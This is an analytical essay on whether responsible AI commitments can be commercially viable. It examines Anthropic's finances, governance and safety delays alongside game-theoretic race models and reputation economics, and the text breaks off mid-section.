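# Can Responsible AI Commitments Be a Viable Business Model When Governments and Competitors Do Not Share Them?

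## What are responsible AI commitments, and what would make them viable as a business?

A responsible AI commitment is an AI company's public promise to accept a cost or limit that the law does not require, for the sake of safety or ethics. The promise can cover how the company trains a model, whom it sells to, when it releases a product or who controls its board. Most large AI developers have made a few such promises. A smaller group presents them as central to its purpose and product. The best known of these safety-focused companies is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

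The promises are hardest to keep for frontier companies, those building the most capable models at a given time. Frontier models cost enormous sums, the leaders are only months apart, and a company that gives something up has no assurance that its rivals will do the same or that its government will require them to.

### What each commitment costs

A safety framework is a company's written policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, tests each new model for it, and promises to put certain protections in place before going further with a model that has it. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea goes back at least to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where the company said it planned to develop models beyond a certain capability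 threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. A companion document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists public goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (getting models to behave as their makers intend) and policy.

A framework requires little more than staff time unless a model crosses a threshold before the protections are ready, in which case the company may have to forgo a launch. Because frameworks are easy to announce and the company can rewrite its own, an announcement alone is weak evidence. Part of the practice is also no longer voluntary. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, recounts that California now requires developers of powerful models to disclose what they are doing to avert catastrophic risks, and that Anthropic endorsed the law, to the White House's displeasure. In California,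 only measures that go beyond this legal minimum are still commitments in the strict sense.

Usage restrictions are contract terms that forbid customers certain uses of a model. Anthropic's *Policy* page, for example, prohibits using Claude for censorship and disinformation. A company with such restrictions loses the business of customers who want the forbidden uses. Those customers may be few, or they may include a government. Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on military use led to a contracting dispute with the US government and a court fight.

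A company that delays a model loses time, and with it sales. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can also finish a model and limit who gets it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models at the same time.

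The cost of safety research is harder to estimate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had in recent months moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Losing their work on the next model probably costs the company more than their salaries. But some safety research also improves the product, so a company that counts all of it as a sacrifice will overstate what it has given up. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that techniques for making models more helpful, honest and harmless are often "economically valuable". It considered one of them, training a model on human ratings of its answers, to be safety research, though people in the field argued over whether it "really" was.

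Governance rules that limit shareholders' power may also lower the price investors will pay for a company's shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through their own company, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot vote out the board for giving up revenue.

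The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is less enthusiastic about this arrangement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which seems to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the structure mainly protects the founders' judgement from investors, and it helps safety for as long as the founders put safety first.

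### The companies, and the price of staying at the frontier

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2020. According to Kahn, they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much weight on commercial products. Amodei told Kahn that at first they had no idea how they would make money. Their revenue came from other businesses, which adopted Claude mainly for writing software. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue now comes from charges for tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions.

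OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, serves mainly consumers, though it also sells businesses access to its models. In late 2025 it had 800 million weekly users and was adding video and shopping features for them. A nonprofit foundation controls it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models, which people use through Google's products and cloud service. Google gets most of its revenue from advertising, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also relies on advertising. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the chatbot Grok, sells subscriptions and now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, a record until Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

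These differences determine which companies can bear a safety cost, meaning the money, time, performance or sales that a company gives up to be safer than it would otherwise be. Google and Meta can fund a year of cautious AI development from advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have to earn the money from AI or raise it from investors who expect the AI business to earn it back.

The best public evidence of how much money that takes is Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. An S-1 must set out the company's finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic's includes a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in an S-1, so the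 figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post, though the company is still presenting itself to people it wants to buy its shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the S-1 to sound like a normal company, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, sets out the quarterly results from the amended filing of 2 November:

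| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on buying computing power at short notice, which costs it significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin leaves out those charges and stock-based pay.

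Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total about $68 billion, less than the spending already committed for the coming year, so Anthropic needs either fast growth or outside funding to pay its staff as well. As recently as December 2025, Amodei teased rivals about their data centre deals and told Kahn that business should be about bringing in cash, "not setting cash on fire".

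Readers will often see a larger figure called run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* gives a run rate of $47 billion around the time Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 in June 2026. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first half of that year was about $16 billion. Both figures can be right when sales are growing this fast, but the company had earned only the $16 billion in those six months.

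### Anthropic's founding argument

Anthropic has explained in several texts why a company that worries about AI would take on expenses like these. Anthropic is an interested party, so its argument is worth examining step by step.

In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to shape its models' character, Askell and Carlsmith write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They call this "a calculated bet".

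The next step in the argument is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic gave several reasons in *Core views*. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them is likely to produce convincing proof. In Anthropic's view, renting access to another company's models would not be enough, because looking inside a model or retraining it requires developing it in-house.

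Askell and Carlsmith also write that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks this influence works and calls it the "Race to the Top". In his account, a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and attracts talent and customers that others then compete for. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates had mentioned it. This is his own recollection, and he names neither the companies nor the practices.

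Safety research gives Anthropic a reason to stay close to the frontier, but not to lead it. The worry in 2023 was that safety researchers would be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier". Anthropic's early conduct fit that reasoning. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Today its *Policy* page describes a company that "builds the world's most capable AI systems". Justifying that lead requires the claim about influence, and Amodei argues that the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

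Critics focus on that concession. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that some of them argued it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a coalition that declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If these critics are right, Anthropic is speeding up some of what was "coming regardless", and the argument's opening condition no longer fully holds. Askell and Carlsmith write that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

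### When governments and competitors do not share the commitments

A government that doesn't share a company's commitments can leave them voluntary for everyone, or it can go further and treat the company as an opponent. The US administration has done some of both. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it played up threats to win rules that it was best placed to meet. That year the administration also pushed for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

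Kahn reports that Vice President JD Vance and other senior White House figures worried that AI safety efforts would hobble the United States in its competition with China. But by the autumn of 2026 the administration had accepted some safety measures. Amodei applauds its steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. He also proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated something similar. But approval does not require competitors to adopt such measures, and in November 2026 Amodei was still only outlining a law that would.

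Competitors can also share a commitment in part. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, publish their own safety frameworks. But a company with such a framework can still sell to customers a rival refuses under its own usage restrictions, or launch a model while the rival delays its launch.

Anthropic will accept a good deal less delay on its own than it thinks all companies should accept together. As a rough comparison, Amodei wants legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting the evaluators, but the six-week delay a month later shows that this conclusion was too strong.

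### Three tests of viability

People who ask whether responsible AI is a viable business tend to run three questions together:

1. Can the company finance itself at the frontier?
2. Does it keep its commitments while doing so?
3. Do others adopt them?

To stay financed, a company needs revenue and investors' money that together cover its computing bill, even if it doesn't make a profit every quarter. Anthropic meets this test for now, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, before its share sale. Its margin for error is thinner than that sum suggests, since price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Strong revenue also doesn't prove that safety attracts customers, since Kahn found that businesses chose Claude largely because it did better at the tasks they cared about,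 especially coding.

A company's commitments have to be specific enough that someone could tell if the company broke them. Judging whether it keeps them then requires looking at the times when doing so hurt its business. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, a claim that needs to be checked case by case.

Adoption is the hardest to establish, because rivals can have similar practices without having been influenced. *Two Anthropics*, an independent analysis from August 2026, notes that rivals have safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but that pressure from regulators on all the companies at once could explain this without Anthropic's influence. The analysis also treats Anthropic's revenue prospects separately from its founding thesis, which seems right, because one could succeed while the other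 fails. A company might grow rich after loosening its promises, which would show only that AI sells. Another might keep every promise, run out of money and leave the frontier to the less careful developers it set out to displace. A practice might also spread to rivals and survive there after the company that started it has dropped it.

Anthropic could make a profit and keep its commitments without anyone else adopting them. That would satisfy investors, but it would fall short of the argument for founding the company, which was that it would lower risk across the whole industry. Anthropic would have made its own models safer while adding another strong competitor to the race.

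## Why might competition punish a company that spends more on safety?

If someone uses an AI model to carry out a cyberattack, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the company that made the model. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and so isn't reflected in the price. If the company pays for tests that prevent the attack, it avoids only the losses it would have suffered itself, through lawsuits or lost customers, and the rest of the benefit goes to other people.

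Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this a typical market failure. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. One of their examples is intimate imagery made with AI without the subject's consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Courts could make the developer pay for some of this harm, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can do this well, because developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

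A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the largest harms are the hardest to charge to it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may therefore give catastrophes too little weight. (All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later co-wrote Claude's constitution.) *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and that each company has a strong incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the losses.

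Even a monopolist would spend too little on safety for these reasons. Competition also penalizes a company for spending more than its rivals, because one that holds a model back for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race each other to ever lower safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies pay for more of the damage their products cause.

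### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. The numbers below are invented profits, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Company A cannot control whether B is careful or fast, so it has to consider both cases. If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 3 by going fast and 2 by being careful. Going fast pays more in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both companies therefore go fast and earn 3 each, half of what they would have earned if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table does not include the harm to outsiders.

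Real companies can choose among many levels of safety, so they may reach the bad outcome gradually, through a race to the bottom. One company trims its testing to gain a few weeks, the others trim theirs to keep up, and the first then has a reason to trim again.

Now suppose some buyers will pay extra for a safer model, and this safety premium adds 3 to a company's earnings if it is the only careful one. A careful company facing a fast rival then earns 5 instead of 2. If both companies are careful, the premium disappears because buyers can get a careful product from either.

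If B goes fast, A now does better by being careful (5) than by going fast (3). But if A is careful, B still earns 8 by going fast and only 6 by being careful. Neither gains by switching, so having one careful company and one fast rival is a stable outcome. The roles could also be reversed. A survives and keeps its commitments, but the practice doesn't spread, and the public is still exposed to whatever B releases.

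A bigger premium for A would not change B's decision, because B would still earn 8 by staying fast and 6 by becoming careful. B would switch only if staying fast lost it more than 2, for example through a fine or a lawsuit. The premium itself could have this effect. If A's extra 3 came from customers who had left B, B's profit would fall from 8 to 5, and B would do better to become careful too. Amodei's "Race to the Top" needs something like this to happen, with rivals losing customers or recruits to the careful company and copying it to win them back. If the premium comes from buyers who would never have dealt with B, A can prosper for years without putting any pressure on B.

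### When cooperation holds

Askell and colleagues use a general version of this table to work out when companies will cooperate on safety. A company is careful if it expects to earn more that way, given the probability *p* that its rival will be careful. They derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

| Condition | What changes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival seems more likely to be careful | *p* rises |
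| Shared upside | Being careful together pays more | 6 rises |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful company costs less | 2 rises |
| Low advantage | Going fast against a careful rival pays less | 8 falls |
| Shared downside | Going fast together pays less | 3 falls |

Under the original payoffs, trust alone does not make caution the better choice. If *p* is the probability that its rival is careful, a careful company expects 2 + 4*p*, while a fast one expects 3 + 5*p*, which is always higher. If a regulator cuts the reward for going fast against a careful rival from 8 to 5, a fast company expects only 3 + 2*p*. Caution then has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is above one half, so reassuring a rival becomes worthwhile.

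The safety premium changes only a company's exposure, but it reverses the effect of trust. If *p* is the probability that its rival will be careful, a company with the premium expects 5 + *p* from being careful and 3 + 5*p* from going fast, so being careful is better only if *p* is below one half. The more confident a company is that its rival will be careful, the more it gains by going fast. Askell and colleagues say in their notes that this reversal occurs in anti-coordination games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

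They also expect cooperation to be easier when companies compete repeatedly, since each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose the two companies play the original game every year, and each stays careful only until the other goes fast. A company that cheats earns 8 the first time and 3 a year after that, while a company that stays careful earns 6 every year if the other does too. Cheating doesn't pay if a company values next year's profit at 40% or more of the same profit this year. This works only if the companies can detect cheating and neither can gain a lead large enough to end the game.

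In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) before OpenAI did. A rival that believed the promise would have less to lose by being careful. The wording leaves OpenAI to judge which projects qualify.

### Racing to the precipice

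The best-known formal model of a race to the bottom in AI comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

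A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

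Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2, so that teams can differ twice as much in capability as in safety:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
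| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them both make disaster more likely. But adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut back on safety, and the winner among many teams is rarely a weak one.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how information affects safety in their model. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes more risk when its lead over the second team is narrower.

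In the model, if a company chooses more safety than its rivals on principle and loses as a result, its precautions have no effect on the chance of disaster, which depends entirely on the winner. This is close to Anthropic's reason for wanting to be at the frontier. The difficulty with that reason is that, in the model, a team can raise its score only by being more capable or less safe.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes two assumptions of the 2013 model. The first is that the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also plays a part, teams have less to gain by cutting safety, and public information often makes the race safer because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The second is that only the winner's system can cause harm. If the losers' systems can too, a losing team's precautions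 reduce the danger, but the race as a whole becomes riskier, partly because each team relies on the others' precautions.

### Race models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models profit-seeking companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, as the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

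In the same model, though, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much companies slow down. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three, and arriving early improves a company's chance of a commercial prize. Gan sets up the model so that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on this research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

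If one company follows that rule alone, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. Under Gan's formula for the prize, the careful company's chance of winning drops from one in three to little more than 1%. A milder cut, to 10% of its computing power, leaves it with about a one-in-five chance of winning and the industry with a 68% risk.

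These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and assumed several other inputs. Rivals could also either slow down or speed up in response to restraint. If one of three companies holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs, so the careful company can't earn a safety premium. The model is therefore a fair estimate of how much a company loses by holding back in a race for future leadership, but a poor guide to whether current sales could fund that restraint.

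Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic that self-interest can restrain a race. In their model, two companies continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which companies respond only to the current state of the race. When the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When the danger is high, racing regardless of safety is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety knowledge is. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

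The penalty for restraint can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, the leader slows down, its rival catches up, and both then race. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. That loss is enough to deter a company that cares only about profit from slowing down. A company that also put some value on preventing a disaster might well accept it, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if companies take account of losses to society.

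People may also race for reasons that have little to do with calculated risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The researchers set the maximum risk from unsafe development at 10%, 60% or 90%. Their planned comparison of these levels did not support their expectation. Exploratory analysis instead linked unsafe choices to the opponent's actions and to the fear of falling behind. Playing a game differs greatly from running an AI company, but the result suggests that a rival's visible restraint may slow a race more than warnings about danger would.

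### Do the assumptions fit AI companies?

In most of these models, whoever arrives first gets the biggest reward. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be wrong for AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The record so far partly supports them. Anthropic held back its first model and still became one of the leaders, while OpenAI and Google also have very large businesses. The size of the reward for arriving early greatly affects the results. When Gan halves the effect of early arrival on the prize, racing companies cut their research from 50% of computing power to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

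A lead may matter more if AI models take over building their successors. Askell and colleagues worried that a sudden jump in capability could put one company years ahead of the next, so far that neither customers nor courts could discipline it. A company's experience of competing in 2026 would then be a poor guide to the competition it faces later.

Another assumption in the models is that safety slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states this as a fact, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival countries, treats safety as a "tax on capability". The assumption is plainly true of a delayed launch, though how much the delay hurts the company varies. The assumption is much weaker for safety research that also improves the product, which companies would do even without a commitment. The models apply best to precautions that customers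 don't notice.

More productive safety research can also lead companies to race faster. In Gan's model, when it becomes more productive for all three companies, each speeds up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. A careful company that gives its methods away should therefore expect to reduce the danger by less than the methods alone would suggest.

A company can respond to a rival's restraint only if it can see it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers have more capable systems internally than the public can use. Fudenberg and Koh find that this kind of secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, cooperation may fail altogether if the lag between building a model and deploying it is too long. This is compatible with the findings of Armstrong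 and colleagues, because the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to each other.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, closes only part of this gap. It provides for outside auditors, but Gan notes that it neither requires the companies to publish the results nor limits how fast they develop AI. Rivals could read Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run, but it would be hard for them to confirm from outside the company that the run hadn't started in secret.

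## When can a company earn back what it spends on safety?

Like rivals, customers can rarely check how carefully a company built its model. In the two-company game, some buyers paid the safer company extra. Whether real buyers would do so depends largely on what they can observe and how soon.

### Paying for quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can destroy a market. The owner knows whether a car is good, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. In one of its examples, put in dollars, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. If everyone could see the quality, both sides could gain from the sale of every car.

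Now suppose buyers can't see a car's quality and the going price is $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. On average these cars are worth $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the average value to buyers drops to about $560. At every price, the average car for sale is worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody trades.

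Any AI company can say its models are safe. Buyers who can't tell a careful company from a careless one will pay both the same, so the careful one has to cover its safety costs out of its profit. Akerlof argues that when buyers judge sellers as a group, most of the return on good quality goes to the group. If a careful company makes people more willing to trust AI, its competitors benefit too.

Buyers can judge some kinds of quality but not others. A coffee drinker can read the price in the shop and judge the taste at home, but can't tell by drinking it whether the grower got a fair deal. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) uses earlier economists' term "credence" attribute for a feature that buyers cannot assess even after using the product. A business using Claude or ChatGPT soon finds out whether the model's code works, but it will probably never find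 out whether the developer properly tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons.

Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. An AI company's guarantee against a catastrophe is worth no more than the company, and licences usually depend on a government. A brand name needs neither, because customers who are let down can retaliate by not buying from the company again.

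### The condition for honesty to pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how well this retaliation works on its own. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers care only about money, and that if a company cheats one customer, all of them know by the next purchase. Even then, the threat of losing customers does not deter a company that sells at cost, because it has no future profits to lose. The price has to be far enough above cost that future profits outweigh whatever the company could save by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra amount customers pay to "protection money".

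*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) works out how large the premium for high quality must be. It was published in 1983 as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. To derive the condition, let *C* be what a company saves each year by cutting corners on safety, *r* the interest rate, and *d* the chance each year that customers notice. Let *π* be the company's yearly profit after all costs, including *C*, while customers trust it.

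If the company cuts corners for a year, it saves *C*. With probability *d* its customers notice, and from the next year on it loses *π* annually. A payment of *π* every year is worth *π*/*r* today, so the expected loss is *dπ*/*r*. Honesty pays if this is at least as large as *C*, which means that

*π* ≥ *rC*/*d*

Suppose *C* is 20 and *r* is 10%. To cover both its safety cost and the premium, the company has to charge 20 + *π* more than a careless rival.

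| Chance per year that customers notice | Premium needed above cost | Extra price compared with a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 22 |
| 50% | 4 | 24 |
| 20% | 10 | 30 |
| 5% | 40 | 60 |
| 1% | 200 | 220 |

The precautions cost 20 in every row. If customers always notice a lapse, they need to pay only a tenth more than that cost to have reason to believe that a profit-seeking company is taking the precautions. If they notice 5% of the time, they need to pay three times the cost. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something that is hard to detect even after purchase.

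Buyers also have to think the precautions are worth the price. A business that expects a careful model to save it 30 a year will pay an extra 22 for it but not an extra 60. At the higher price, it goes without the precautions, even though they cost only 20 to provide. Klein and Leffler note that buyers may settle for the minimum quality even where a high enough price would have kept sellers honest.

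A company will struggle to earn back what it spends on precautions against a rare catastrophe. Customers seldom learn that a company has skipped these precautions, so they would have to pay a very high premium to make skipping them unprofitable. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so a customer gains little by paying that premium. Customers therefore reward reliability they can see far more than protection against disasters that may never happen.

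The condition applies to a company that would cheat whenever it was profitable. If a company's leaders care about safety for its own sake, they may keep their promises even without a premium, and then the company needs to recover only the 20. But customers can't observe the leaders' motives any better than they can observe the tests, and a careless company can claim to have the same motives.

### What changes the premium

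The premium also depends on things other than how often customers notice. This table changes one thing at a time in the example.

| What differs | Customers always notice | They notice 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 40 |
| Customers judge the company monthly instead of yearly | 0.16 | 37 |
| Sales grow by 5% a year | 0.95 | 19 |
| The law already requires half of the safety spending | 1 | 20 |
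| The company discounts the future at 30% a year | 6 | 120 |
| A careful company also has a 5% chance per year of losing its reputation | 3.2 | 60 |

AI companies bill by the month or by the token, so a customer who spots unreliable work can leave almost at once. It therefore costs a company very little to stay honest about quality that customers can see. Frequent billing hardly helps with hidden lapses, because a customer is also much less likely to notice one in a single month than over a longer billing period.

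Klein and Leffler point out that growth helps, because a company gaining customers has more to lose. This should favour Anthropic. But its computing bills are so large that it may also need cash urgently, and so value next year's profits much less than this year's. The 30% rate represents this case.

In the last row, a careful company can lose its reputation through no fault of its own, for instance because a rival's accident turns customers against AI in general. Being careful then protects less of the company's future income, so it is only worthwhile if customers pay more.

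Klein and Leffler also show that if everybody knows when a company will stop trading, it will cheat in its final year because it has no later sales to lose. Its customers expect this and pay only for minimum quality that year, so the company has no reason to be honest in the year before, and so on back to the start. If the date is uncertain, the company can still have a reason to be honest. A company that expects someone to win the AI race within a few years is in a similar position to one with a known end date, because it may not count on having ordinary customers afterwards.

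Independent audits could reduce the premium from 40 to 4 if they raised the chance of noticing a lapse from 5% to 50%. But customers would have to see the results, and the White House accord does not ensure that they will.

A legal minimum works differently, by limiting how much a company can save by cheating. Shapiro finds that it lowers the price premium on everything above the minimum, but hurts buyers who would have preferred something cheaper and worse. It also reduces the value of an existing good reputation, so in his model a company with a good name loses money when the standard rises. This weakens the accusation that Anthropic supports regulation for its own profit. However, the model omits compliance costs, which may burden smaller competitors more.

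Even a company that gets its premium may have little left over. In Shapiro's model, a new company has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until customers learn the difference, and the later premium only repays that loss. In Klein and Leffler's version, companies compete the profit away by spending on things they cannot resell, such as advertising or an expensive shopfront. This spending still gives a company a reason to maintain quality, because it loses the investment if its customers leave.

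Klein and Leffler would also count long supplier contracts as hostages if a company can't easily get out of them. Anthropic's computing commitments might qualify, although the company could perhaps resell some of the capacity. A company's other products can also be hostages. If people let down by Gemini also stopped using Google's other services, Google would have more to lose from a lapse than a company that sells only AI.

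### Selling safety to other businesses

Much of the AI industry's revenue comes from businesses that build a model into their own products. These businesses may care more about the model's mistakes than consumers do, because their own customers will blame them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the paper's main model, the firms bear all the losses from such accidents, and the provider faces no liability or damage to its reputation.

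The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
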